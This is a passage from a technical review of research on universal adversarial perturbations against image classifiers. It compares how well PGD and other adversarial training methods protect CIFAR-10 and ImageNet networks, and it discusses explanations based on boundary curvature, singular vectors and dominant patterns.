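Mummadi and colleagues describe their scores as upper bounds on robustness, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller budget. Their search halves the range from 0 to 255, so the second budget it tries is normally 63.75. When an attack fails, the search moves to larger budgets and never returns to smaller ones, so an unlucky early failure inflates the final score further.

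This probably explains some strange scores. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the CIFAR-10 networks with training budgets of 18, 22 and 26 score 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. For the middle network to score 93.3, the attack must have failed at a budget of 63.75, although it succeeded at that budget or below on the other two networks. A failed attack seems more likely than a jump in robustness that disappears at the next training budget. With $\sigma = 0.7$ there are two more scores of this kind, 95.6 and 89.7.

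Scores that look too low are harder to dismiss, because each comes with a perturbation that works. On the ImageNet subset with $\sigma = 0.5$, the scores for training budgets of 6, 8 and 10 fall from 23.9 to 17.9 to 13.9. The network with a training budget of 10 is easier to attack than the one with a budget of 2, which scores 17.9, and its clean accuracy is also 7 points lower. Chance differences between training runs may be the cause, but it is hard to tell because the published tables give one value per setting and no measure of spread.

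The CIFAR-10 scores also come from only 512 test images, so a measured error of 75 percent is uncertain by nearly 4 points in either direction. The ImageNet scores use all 10,000 validation images of the subset. The attack took 20 steps there instead of 200, though each step used a much larger batch.

None of this weakens the broad pattern much. The lowest of the 36 CIFAR-10 scores is 28.1, nearly twice the undefended network's 14.9, and the lowest of the 18 ImageNet scores is 13.9, compared with 8.4. Mummadi and colleagues also tested a different attack, the older DeepFool loop, at a fixed universal budget of 20. PGD training still gave a better balance of clean accuracy and robustness than an earlier defence that trains on a stored set of universal perturbations. However, these tables don't provide enough evidence to rank neighbouring settings.

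### The floor for current models

Per-input robustness has improved greatly since these experiments, which also raises the minimum accuracy that models keep under universal attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table compares the leaderboard's figures with those of the PGD-trained network from Shafahi and colleagues' experiment. Its last column shows the gap between the two accuracies, which is the most accuracy a universal attack within the budget could remove.

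| Model | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Per-input robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-trained network | 8 | 87.25 | 45.8 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 listed models | 8 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust listed model | 8 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 18 |
| ImageNet, average of 30 listed models | 4 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 26 |
| ImageNet, most robust listed model | 4 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 17 |

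The most robust CIFAR-10 model should therefore have a universal robust accuracy between 75.28 and 93.6 percent at a budget of 8, a range less than half as wide as the older network's. On ImageNet, the corresponding range is 62.12 to 78.80 percent, but only for budgets up to 4.

AutoAttack is a strong test but not a proof, so any perturbation it missed would lower the floor. The top models on both datasets also use MeanSparse, a method that makes a network's internal features sparser after training, so their scores don't come from adversarial training alone. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what the best methods of 2025 and 2026 can do.

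Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Recent universal attacks on robust models

Direct tests of new universal attacks on PGD-trained models are scarce. Papers that propose such attacks often test them on ordinary networks instead. For example, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) tests its attack on five classic ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to a 152-layer residual network, at a budget of 10.

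*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test on robust models. Its attacker has no access to the target network or its training data, and instead uses CLIP, a public model that places images and text descriptions in a common space. The attack adds one perturbation to many public images and measures how each image moves in that space. It then adjusts the perturbation until the images move towards the text for a chosen class, such as "ship", and away from the texts for other classes. Random rotations, shifts and covered-up regions during this process keep the perturbation from depending too closely on features specific to CLIP.

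With a budget of 32, the perturbation made undefended CIFAR-10 networks assign an average of 96.5 percent of images to the chosen class. When Xu and colleagues tested it on 13 defended models from RobustBench, the success rate fell to between 14.7 and 30.4 percent. All 13 models use some form of adversarial training, usually alongside extra data, special architectures or a combination of several networks. They still classified between 55.7 and 63.5 percent of the perturbed images correctly, compared with about 1 percent for undefended networks in the paper's other CIFAR-10 tests.

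This is substantial but far from complete protection against a perturbation four times the usual training budget of 8. The 13 models lost between 20 and 36 points of accuracy. The three with clean accuracy above 95 percent lost the most or close to it, and the one with the lowest clean accuracy, 83.5 percent, lost the least. As a result, the models were all within 8 points of one another under attack, and higher accuracy on clean images did not reliably mean higher accuracy under this perturbation.

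The test also overstates how robust the defences are. The attacker never used the defended models' gradients, and targeted one particular class even though any misclassification would have lowered accuracy. A white-box universal attack at a budget of 32 would presumably lower accuracy further, but Xu and colleagues did not run one on these models.

Weng and colleagues tested transfer in a similar way on ImageNet. They used several different losses to compute universal perturbations with a budget of 10 on an ordinary 50-layer residual network, then applied them to versions of the same architecture that were adversarially trained with tiny budgets of 0.5 and 1. The perturbations changed 8 to 20 percent of the robust networks' predictions, compared with 71 to 98 percent of the original network's.

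That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the training, because perturbations generally weaken when applied to another network. A fairer baseline is four other undefended networks, where the same perturbations changed between 33 and 78 percent of predictions on average, depending on the loss and method. The robust networks still do much better than that. But as with the CLIP attack, the result provides little evidence about perturbations computed on the robust network itself.

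### ImageNet at larger budgets

Shafahi and colleagues argued in 2018 that per-input adversarial training was not an option for ImageNet at the budgets common in universal attacks. They wrote that it took too much computation for large datasets and that no ImageNet model could resist per-input attacks at a budget of 10.

The point about computation no longer holds. RobustBench lists 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models, and their average clean accuracy rose from 62.56 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 percent for those from 2024. Even in 2018, Mummadi and colleagues trained on their 200-class subset at budgets up to 26. At a training budget of 10 with $\sigma = 1$, their network kept 63.5 percent clean accuracy and needed a universal perturbation of 27.9 to reach 75 percent error. They did not report its accuracy under per-input attacks, so the result shows that training at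 a large budget can help against universal perturbations, but not that it produces per-input robustness at that budget.

The leaderboard offers no counterexample to the point about robustness at a budget of 10. Its ImageNet models are tested against attacks at a budget of 4, less than half of what universal attacks on ImageNet normally use, and the best of them classifies only 62.12 percent of images correctly. That figure is therefore not a floor for accuracy under the standard universal attacks at 10. It is an open question how much accuracy the best current ImageNet models would keep under a white-box version of those attacks.

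## Why did some experiments find little or no protection?

Some adversarially trained networks do much worse against universal perturbations than the networks described so far. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, standard adversarial training gave no protection at all. In another study, researchers briefly fine-tuned networks with PGD, and universal perturbations still pushed almost half of the images into the attacker's chosen class. These experiments used quite different procedures under the name "adversarial training", which explains a good part of the disagreement, but the CIFAR-10 result remains partly unexplained.

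### No protection at a budget of 16

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways: on clean images only, with standard adversarial training, and with their own method, fictitious play. They then attacked each version with universal perturbations at a budget of 16. The network trained only on clean images did badly, as expected. The adversarially trained network also did badly, which surprised the researchers. They wrote that standard adversarial training "does not provide any robustness" in this setting. It also gave the lowest clean accuracy of the three. Fictitious play did best under attack and lowered clean accuracy only slightly.

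Their attack ran for 20,000 steps, with 100 images per step. Most universal attacks average the gradients of a batch and then take the sign. This one takes the sign for each image and then averages:

$$v \leftarrow \Pi\Big(v + \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_v L(\theta, x_i+v, y_i)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose nine images in a batch of ten have a gradient of 0.1 at some pixel, and the tenth has a gradient of −5. The average gradient is −0.41, so the usual method lowers the pixel because of a single image. Averaging the signs instead gives +0.8, which raises the pixel. This gives every image equal weight, which has some of the same effect as capping the loss.

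Pérolat and colleagues plot their results as curves and give no table of accuracies, so they may have described a small effect as "no robustness". They also ran experiments on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, at a budget of 8, and on ImageNet at a budget of 24. On CIFAR-100, the fictitious-play network was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images. But they discuss standard adversarial training only for CIFAR-10, so their negative finding comes from one network and one budget.

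### Training on every past perturbation

In fictitious play, a method from game theory, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves rather than only the latest one. Pérolat and colleagues describe training as a game between a classifier and a "conman", who picks one perturbation for the whole dataset. A classifier that trains only against the conman's latest perturbation may lose its robustness to earlier ones. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move is easy to exploit.

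In each round, the classifier trains on clean images and on images with the stored perturbations added. The researchers then compute a new universal perturbation against the updated classifier and store it for later rounds. The perturbations take little storage, since each is no larger than one image.

The full algorithm would also keep every past classifier and pick one at random for each prediction. To avoid this, Pérolat and colleagues train one network on the average of the losses that the separate classifiers would have minimised. If $D_0$ is the clean dataset and $D_j$ the dataset with the $j$-th perturbation added, the loss is

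$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[L(f, D_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=0}^{i-1} L(f, D_j)\Big].$$

Older datasets appear in more of these terms, so they get more weight. With three stored perturbations ($n=4$), the clean images get 61.7 percent of the weight, and the perturbations get 21.7, 11.7 and 5.0 percent, from oldest to newest. With 44 stored perturbations, the clean images get about 12 percent. In simple two-player games where each side can compute its best response exactly, the players' average behaviour approaches an optimal strategy. Neural networks only approximate a best response, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

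### A rerun with the opposite ranking

Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a version of fictitious play. At a given clean accuracy, these networks withstood smaller universal perturbations than those from every form of adversarial training they tested, including ordinary PGD training. Fictitious play also took 3,840 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 189 for PGD training.

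The rerun differs from the original in ways that could matter. In the original, a round on CIFAR-10 lasted 10,000 weight updates of 256 images each, or about 50 passes through the training set. Mummadi and colleagues added a new perturbation after every pass and stopped after 45. They gave perturbed images a fixed weight of 0.25 and computed the perturbations with the older DeepFool loop. They acknowledge that they did not copy the original setup exactly, but report a similar balance of clean accuracy and robustness.

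Training on DeepFool perturbations probably put the rerun at a disadvantage, because the main test used a gradient attack. When Mummadi and colleagues attacked with DeepFool instead, they claimed that shared adversarial training with groups of 64 images beat fictitious play, but they did not claim this for PGD training. So whether PGD training beats fictitious play may well depend on the attack.

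The rerun didn't repeat the adversarial training from the original experiment, so it can't explain why that training failed. The PGD-trained networks in the comparison were Mummadi and colleagues' own, with a different architecture and different settings. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, a later comparison from 2021, also found that standard adversarial training made "non-trivial gains in robustness" against universal perturbations, with some loss of clean accuracy.

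### What could explain the conflict

Pérolat and colleagues attribute their result to the size of the perturbation, since 16 is large by the standards of adversarial training. They don't give the perturbation budget they trained with, but they computed the training images by Mądry and colleagues' procedure. If they also kept that paper's CIFAR-10 budget of 8, the attack was twice as large as any perturbation the network had trained on, and robustness to per-input attacks at 8 doesn't guarantee robustness at 16.

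Per-input robustness can collapse when the attack budget is twice the training budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports on a network trained with PGD at a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network classified 72.98 percent of images correctly under per-input attacks at that budget, but only 8.35 percent at 0.2. Universal attacks are more constrained, so accuracy under them may not fall as fast.

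In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments it fell much more slowly. Their runs with $\sigma = 0.5$ are the closest match to Pérolat and colleagues' setup, because both gave clean and adversarial images equal weight. With a training budget of 8, a universal perturbation had to reach 42.3 to cause 75 percent error. Even with a training budget of 2, it had to reach 30.6, about twice the 14.9 needed for the undefended network. If these scores are roughly right, an attack at 16 should have left a clear difference between the adversarially trained network and the ordinary one. A large attack budget is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

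The same runs suggest that the share of clean images is not the main cause. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 (equal weighting) to 0.9 at a training budget of 8 increases the score from 42.3 to 50.6, so equal weighting loses some protection but keeps most of it.

Architecture is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pérolat and colleagues used a plain stack of eleven convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. By a rough count it has 8 million weights, about twice as many as Mummadi and colleagues' residual network, so it is unlikely to have been too small. But it lacks residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers. Mummadi and colleagues cite earlier work on image segmentation in which such connections made networks more robust. Nobody in this dispute trained both architectures with the same settings, so it isn't clear how much the connections matter here.

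The learning-rate schedule in the original experiment runs to 450,000 updates, or more than 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, so too little training is not a plausible cause. After so many passes, the network may have overfit, making it more robust to perturbations of its training images than of new ones.

The remaining possible explanation is the attack used for scoring. At each trial budget, Mummadi and colleagues ran 200 steps with 16 images each, so their attack processed 3,200 images. Pérolat and colleagues' attack processed 2 million. The attacks differ less in strength than in the number of images processed, because the longer one took tiny steps. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a pixel would need more than 3,000 steps to reach the edge of the budget, even if every image pushed it in the same direction. But in a robust network, few directions work on many images at once, and a short,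 noisy search could easily miss them. If so, Mummadi and colleagues' scores are too high, and the two results are closer than they look.

Researchers could settle much of this fairly simply by training both architectures with PGD at budgets of 8 and 16, running the 20,000-step attack on all four networks, and reporting their accuracy at several budgets. For now, the most likely explanation seems to be a mismatch in budgets combined with a more thorough attack, but this is tentative.

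### A weak attack in training

The quality of the attack used in training also matters a great deal. The clearest evidence is Shafahi and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, whose accuracy fell from 91.42 percent on clean inputs to 51.0 percent under their universal attack. That is a drop of about 40 points, compared with about 1 point for the PGD-trained network and 86 for the one with ordinary training. All three had the same type of architecture.

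Training on FGSM images therefore gave partial protection, even though the network had no measurable robustness to per-input PGD. FGSM no longer worked as an attack on this network, which classified FGSM images more accurately (95.2 percent) than clean ones. One possible reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM images can learn to predict the label from the perturbation.

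Shafahi and colleagues also ran per-input PGD on the ordinary network and tested the FGSM-trained network on the resulting images. It classified only 53.9 percent of them correctly. These perturbations, made without the FGSM-trained network's gradients, did far more damage than FGSM with full access to that network, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

Adding a random step before FGSM during training helped only slightly. A network trained this way was 57.0 percent accurate under the universal attack, while per-input PGD still reduced its accuracy to zero.

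This suggests that the PGD steps used in training could also explain the negative CIFAR-10 result. Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, could have produced a network more like the FGSM-trained one. Pérolat and colleagues don't report the number or size of the steps they used.

### Short fine-tuning on little data

The other discouraging result comes from a different situation, in which someone receives a finished network from a third party and wants to repair it with a small set of clean images. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) limits that set to at most 5 percent of the training data. It tests seven networks across five datasets, from ImageNet to satellite images and photographs of sign-language letters. The attacker tries to make the network predict one particular class, with a budget of 10.

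Their own method starts from an observation about the networks' hidden layers. They convert a layer's activations into shares $p_k$ that add up to one, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is high when many neurons contribute and low when a few dominate. For example, $H$ is 1.39 for four neurons at 0.25 each, but 0.17 for one at 0.97 and three at 0.01. In the deep layers of the networks, images with a universal perturbation had unusually low entropy. On one ImageNet network, the average was 5.62 for perturbed images and 7.1 for clean ones. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that a few strong features from the perturbation outweigh the many features of the image.

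Democratic Training trains the network to handle that state. It perturbs each clean image within the budget, using several gradient steps that lower the entropy of a late layer. The network then trains on a weighted mix of the clean and low-entropy images, all with their correct labels.

The researchers compared this with several other fine-tuning methods. They matched the number of clean images and, for the two basic PGD versions, the number of attack steps.

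| Fine-tuning method | Targeted attack success rate (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.4 | 12.6 | n/a |
| PGD, any wrong class | 45.5 | 29.5 | −16.8 |
| PGD, aimed at the attacker's class | 16.7 | 46.4 | −10.4 |
| Ten precomputed universal perturbations | 22.3 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 2.2 | 81.6 | −11.0 |
| Democratic Training | 2.8 | 69.3 | −2 |

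The first and last rows average seven networks, and the other rows average six. This makes little difference, since Democratic Training's figures are 2.6 and 66.5 percent without the CIFAR-10 network.

PGD fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate by more than a third and more than doubled accuracy under attack. But it raised that accuracy by about 17 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about as much, which is a poor trade-off. It was much more effective when the defender knew the attacker's target class, although a real defender would rarely have that information.

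TRADES is also a per-input method. It trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar predictions when PGD-style steps perturb them. The attack success rate against it was 2.2 percent, the lowest in the table, so the results don't show that per-input training in general fails against universal perturbations. However, the accuracy figures for TRADES are hard to reconcile. The networks' clean accuracy averaged about 81 percent before fine-tuning, so a loss of 11 points should leave about 70 percent. The reported accuracy under attack is 81.6 percent, but a perturbation designed to cause errors should not raise accuracy by 12 points. The reported loss and the accuracy under attack may come from different sets of images or networks, so neither figure should carry much weight.

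### Was the comparison fair to PGD training?

The comparison is a reasonable test of quick repairs but not of PGD training, which normally uses the whole dataset and takes much longer. One of the datasets, Caltech101, has about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. Five percent of that is at most 450 pictures, fewer than five per category. Fine-tuning can work with enough data and time, as Mummadi and colleagues showed with 65 passes through the full CIFAR-10 training set.

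Even after fine-tuning on ten universal perturbations aimed at the right class, the attack success rate in this setting was still 22.3 percent. The limited data and training probably made several methods less effective, whatever kind of perturbation they used.

Democratic Training did well under the same limits, but like PGD training, it computes a separate perturbation for each image. It is essentially per-input adversarial training with an attack that minimizes entropy instead of maximizing loss. Its advantage seems to come from that change in objective, not from sharing a perturbation across images.

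The size of the advantage is uncertain because the 2.8 percent figure comes from perturbations computed on the original networks. When Sun and colleagues computed new perturbations on six repaired networks, the average success rate rose to 23.6 percent and accuracy under attack fell to 48.6 percent. On the Caltech101 network, the attack succeeded on 40.9 percent of images. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they also recomputed the perturbations for the PGD-tuned networks. If they did, the fair comparison is 23.6 against 45.5 percent, a much smaller gap than in the table. If they reused the old perturbations, a new attack would probably do more damage to the PGD-tuned networks.

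Democratic Training is also weaker against untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. Untargeted perturbations changed 90.7 percent of predictions before Democratic Training and 30.0 percent after it. On one ImageNet network, they still changed 55.9 percent afterward.

Protection also depends on the perturbation budget. Sun and colleagues repaired an ImageNet network at a budget of 10 and tested it with perturbations of other sizes. The repaired network's accuracy was 69.9 percent at 5, 61.7 percent at 10 and 36.4 percent at 15. The undefended network's accuracy was 2.7 percent at 15, so the repair still helped beyond the trained budget, though much less.

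### The results side by side

In the table below, the PGD-trained networks that did well were trained on the full training set for at least 65 epochs. The weak results involve FGSM in training, very little data, or an attack that was probably larger than the perturbation budget used in training. Only the last explanation relies on a guess about what the researchers did.

| Study and training method | Training budget | Attack budget | Length of training | Result under universal attack |
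|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, PGD | 8 | 8 | about 205 passes | 86.1% accuracy |
| Shafahi and colleagues, FGSM | 8 | 8 | about 205 passes | 51.0% accuracy |
| Mummadi and colleagues, PGD with half the weight on clean images | 8 | smallest that works | 65 passes, after ordinary training | 75% error at a budget of 42.3 |
| Pérolat and colleagues, PGD with half the weight on clean images | not given | 16 | more than 2,000 passes | no robustness |
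| Sun and colleagues, PGD | probably 10 | 10 | short fine-tuning, at most 5% of the data | 29.5% accuracy, 45.5% targeted success |
| Sun and colleagues, TRADES | not given | 10 | not given | 81.6% accuracy, 2.2% targeted success |

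## What could make a model resist one kind of attack and not the other?

On CIFAR-10, PGD training protected Shafahi and colleagues' network far better against a universal perturbation than against per-input attacks. A universal attacker has to use the same perturbation on every image, but that restriction can't be the whole reason, because the undefended network was almost equally vulnerable to both attacks. PGD training must therefore weaken something that lets one perturbation work on many images. Researchers have looked for it in the geometry of decision boundaries and in the patterns that networks respond to. They mostly tested undefended networks, so whether their explanations apply to PGD-trained networks is often inferred rather than tested.

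### Boundaries that bend the same way

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it puts in one class from those it puts in another. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label moves the image to the nearest point on the boundary and meets the boundary at a right angle. If every boundary were flat, one perturbation could move many images across their boundaries only if the smallest perturbations for those images pointed in similar directions.

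Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that a universal direction exists if, for nearly all images, the smallest change that alters the label lies close to a space of $m$ dimensions, out of the input's $d$. Moving each image a distance of order $\sqrt{m}$ along this direction, either forwards or backwards, changes most labels. Random noise needs a far larger distance, of order $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with ten classes, $m$ is only nine. For deep networks, however, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, and the bound becomes too loose to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

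The researchers therefore examined curvature. Suppose two images are points on a sheet of paper, and the nearest boundary lies one unit above the first and one unit below the second. A per-input attacker can change both labels by moving the first image up and the second down. A universal attacker has to move both images the same way, and moving them up changes only the first label. If the boundaries are straight horizontal lines, moving sideways changes neither label.

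Now bend each boundary around its image, so that it follows a circle of radius $R$. A sideways step crosses the boundary after a distance of

$$\sqrt{R^2-(R-1)^2} = \sqrt{2R-1}.$$

With $R=5$, a sideways step of 3 units changes both labels. With $R=50$, the boundaries are much flatter and the step must be almost 10 units long, although the nearest boundary is still one unit from each image. So flattening the boundaries can make a universal attack much harder without making per-input attacks any harder.

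Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, draw a similar picture and point out that the boundary only has to lie inside a circle, not follow it exactly, since a step that leaves the circle must then have crossed the boundary. They also explain that an attack depends on how the boundary bends over a distance about as long as the perturbation, rather than on its curvature at a single point. This distinction matters because many networks are piecewise linear, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces and the curvature at any single point is either zero or undefined.

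The theorem in the 2017 analysis extends the picture to many dimensions. Suppose there is a space of $m$ dimensions in which the boundaries near almost all images bend around them with curvature of at least $\kappa$, except in a share $\beta$ of directions. If the nearest boundary is one unit away from every image, some universal perturbation of length

$$\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

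changes at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of the labels. With $m=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 3 units for a curvature of 0.25 and about 16 units for a curvature of 0.025. High curvature in shared directions therefore guarantees a small universal perturbation. Low curvature only removes the guarantee, and doesn't prove that the network is robust.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, a small network, trained normally on CIFAR-10. They used 100 training images to find the directions in which the boundaries bend most on average, then drew random vectors from the space spanned by the top few. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85 percent of new images, and were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. The DeepFool loop did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. The boundaries were almost flat in random directions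 of the full input space.

The successful vectors also differed a lot from one another. This may be why retraining on a stored set of universal perturbations helps so little, since a network can learn to resist the stored ones while remaining vulnerable to other combinations of the same directions.

### What adversarial training does to curvature

Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network for 20 passes on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with DeepFool. They then computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. These eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss in 3,072 directions. Averaged over 100 test images, they were much smaller after fine-tuning.

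A flatter loss also narrows the gap between FGSM and PGD, because an attack gains little from recomputing a gradient that hardly changes from step to step. At a budget of 4, the original network's accuracy was 38.0 percent under FGSM and 0.2 percent under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0 percent under FGSM and 56.9 percent under PGD.

To test whether flatness itself causes robustness, the researchers trained other networks without any adversarial images. They added a penalty on the change in the gradient over a short step of length $h$ in the direction $z$ of the gradient's sign:

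$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2.$$

At a budget of 8, a network trained with this penalty was 36.3 percent accurate under per-input PGD, compared with 43.7 percent after PGD training and 0.0 percent after ordinary training. With a larger architecture, accuracy was 41.4 percent with the penalty and 45.8 percent with PGD training. Flattening the loss therefore seems to account for most of PGD training's benefit against per-input attacks.

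The study also measured the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, which may bear on universal attacks. The cosine of this angle averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, which corresponds to roughly 65 and 26 degrees. The direction of greatest curvature therefore shifted from largely sideways to the gradient to roughly along it, where a per-input attack would go anyway. In the two-image picture, a shared perturbation depends on the sideways curvature.

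This explanation fits the experimental results well, but nobody has tested all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the loss around single images after fine-tuning with DeepFool, not PGD. They didn't run a universal attack or check whether the remaining curved directions were still the same from image to image.

### Directions that a layer amplifies

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, studied hidden layers instead of boundaries. A small perturbation $v$ changes a layer's output by about $J(x)v$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each of the layer's outputs with respect to each pixel value. In two dimensions, $J(x)$ turns a circle of equally long perturbations into an ellipse. The perturbation that lands farthest from the ellipse's center is the leading singular vector, and the factor by which it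 grows is the leading singular value.

For a universal perturbation, they add up the effect over a batch of images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty = \varepsilon}\; \sum_j \big\|J(x_j)\,v\big\|_q^q.$$

This is the same as stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix and finding its leading singular vector, with length measured by the $q$-norm with $q=10$ instead of the usual $q=2$.

The difference between the two attacks depends on whether the images share their sensitive directions. Suppose a layer stretches horizontal perturbations fivefold and leaves vertical ones unchanged. If this holds for every image, the best per-input perturbation is also the best universal one. Now suppose instead that each of 100 images has its own direction of fivefold stretch, at right angles to all the others. The layer can still stretch a per-input perturbation fivefold on every image. But a universal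 perturbation spread evenly over the 100 directions has only a tenth of its length in each, so the layer stretches it by a factor of about 1.1.

In undefended ImageNet networks, images seem to share sensitive directions. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed singular vectors from 64 images, scaled them to a budget of 10 and added them to 50,000 validation images. The best vectors changed 60 percent of predictions for VGG-19, 52 percent for VGG-16 and 44 percent for a 50-layer residual network. In one test, a vector computed from only 16 images changed 56 percent of predictions.

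However, the singular value doesn't reliably predict how well a particular perturbation works. In VGG-19, the perturbation from a layer with a singular value of 785 changed 60 percent of predictions, while the one from a deeper layer with a value of 3,064 changed 52 percent. A large change in a hidden layer evidently doesn't always change the predicted label. The researchers suggested penalising large Jacobians during training as a defence but left this for later work.

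Adversarial training already has a similar effect. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that singular values for 200 test images and their perturbed versions were much smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Per-input perturbations still lined up closely with the leading singular vectors in the adversarially trained networks.

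Smaller singular values should weaken per-input and universal attacks alike. Universal attacks weaken much more, and explaining that would also require the leading singular vectors of different images to become less similar. The 2019 measurements treat each image separately, so they can't show whether this happens. A fairly direct test would be to compute the stacked singular vector on a PGD-trained network and compare its stretch with the average for single images.

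### Patterns that drown out the image

Another explanation concerns how the network responds to the perturbation on its own. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a network an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two, then compared the logits (the scores for all classes before the network converts them into probabilities). If the logits for the sum correlate strongly with those for the perturbation and weakly with those for the image, the perturbation dominates.

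They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two photographs the same label as one of them, and the correlation correctly identified which one in 96 percent of these cases. When they then added random noise to an image, the logits for the noisy image had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the original, as expected if the image dominates.

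When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, but less strongly. Per-input PGD perturbations, by contrast, behaved like noise when given to the network alone. When they were added to an image, the logits still resembled those for the image more than those for the perturbation, even though the predicted label had changed. A per-input perturbation seems to work only when added to the image it was made for.

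Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image acts as noise for the universal perturbation. If so, an attacker shouldn't need the network's own training images, because any photographs would provide suitable noise. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations with a budget of 10 on GoogLeNet using four collections of photographs. The average success rate over eight target classes was 59.9 percent with ImageNet and between 58.9 and 60.0 percent with three unrelated collections. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the photographs contribute something. The finding also agrees with the low entropy that Sun and colleagues measured in deep layers, where a few strong features outweighed the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested only undefended networks.

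### Strong patterns with little information

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal and per-input perturbations on ten broad classes built from ImageNet, such as birds, trucks and fungi. They mostly limited the total length of each perturbation to 6, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. They designed every perturbation to make the model predict a chosen class.

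When magnified, universal perturbations contained patches that a person could recognise, such as a faint bird's head. To test whether these patches mattered to the network, the researchers cut 64 random squares out of a perturbation and tried each one alone. The squares that worked best also looked most like the target class. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them across the image, whereas the success rate of per-input perturbations fell to the 10 percent expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

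It would be natural to expect the more recognisable perturbations to carry more information about the classes. The researchers tested this by training new networks on deliberately mislabelled data:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class at random.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network predict the target class.
3. Label the image with the target class, whatever it really shows.
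4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The perturbation is the only part of each training image related to its label. Networks trained on per-input perturbations still classified 74.5 percent of normal test images correctly, compared with 23.2 percent for those trained on universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.3 and 23.3 percent.

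Most of the information disappeared when a perturbation had to work on even a modest number of images.

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of the new network (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

Having to work on several images seems to change the kind of pattern the attack finds, not just split the perturbation budget between them. Accuracy was 57.1 percent when two images shared a full-length perturbation, but 76.6 percent when each image had its own perturbation of half that length.

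These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account, because a universal perturbation can dominate an existing network's output without helping a new network much in learning to recognize real birds. The two studies suggest that universal attacks rely on a small set of patterns to which undefended networks are too sensitive, while per-input attacks can use a much larger set of cues. A training method could plausibly remove the excess sensitivity to the small set and still leave many of the other cues open to attack.

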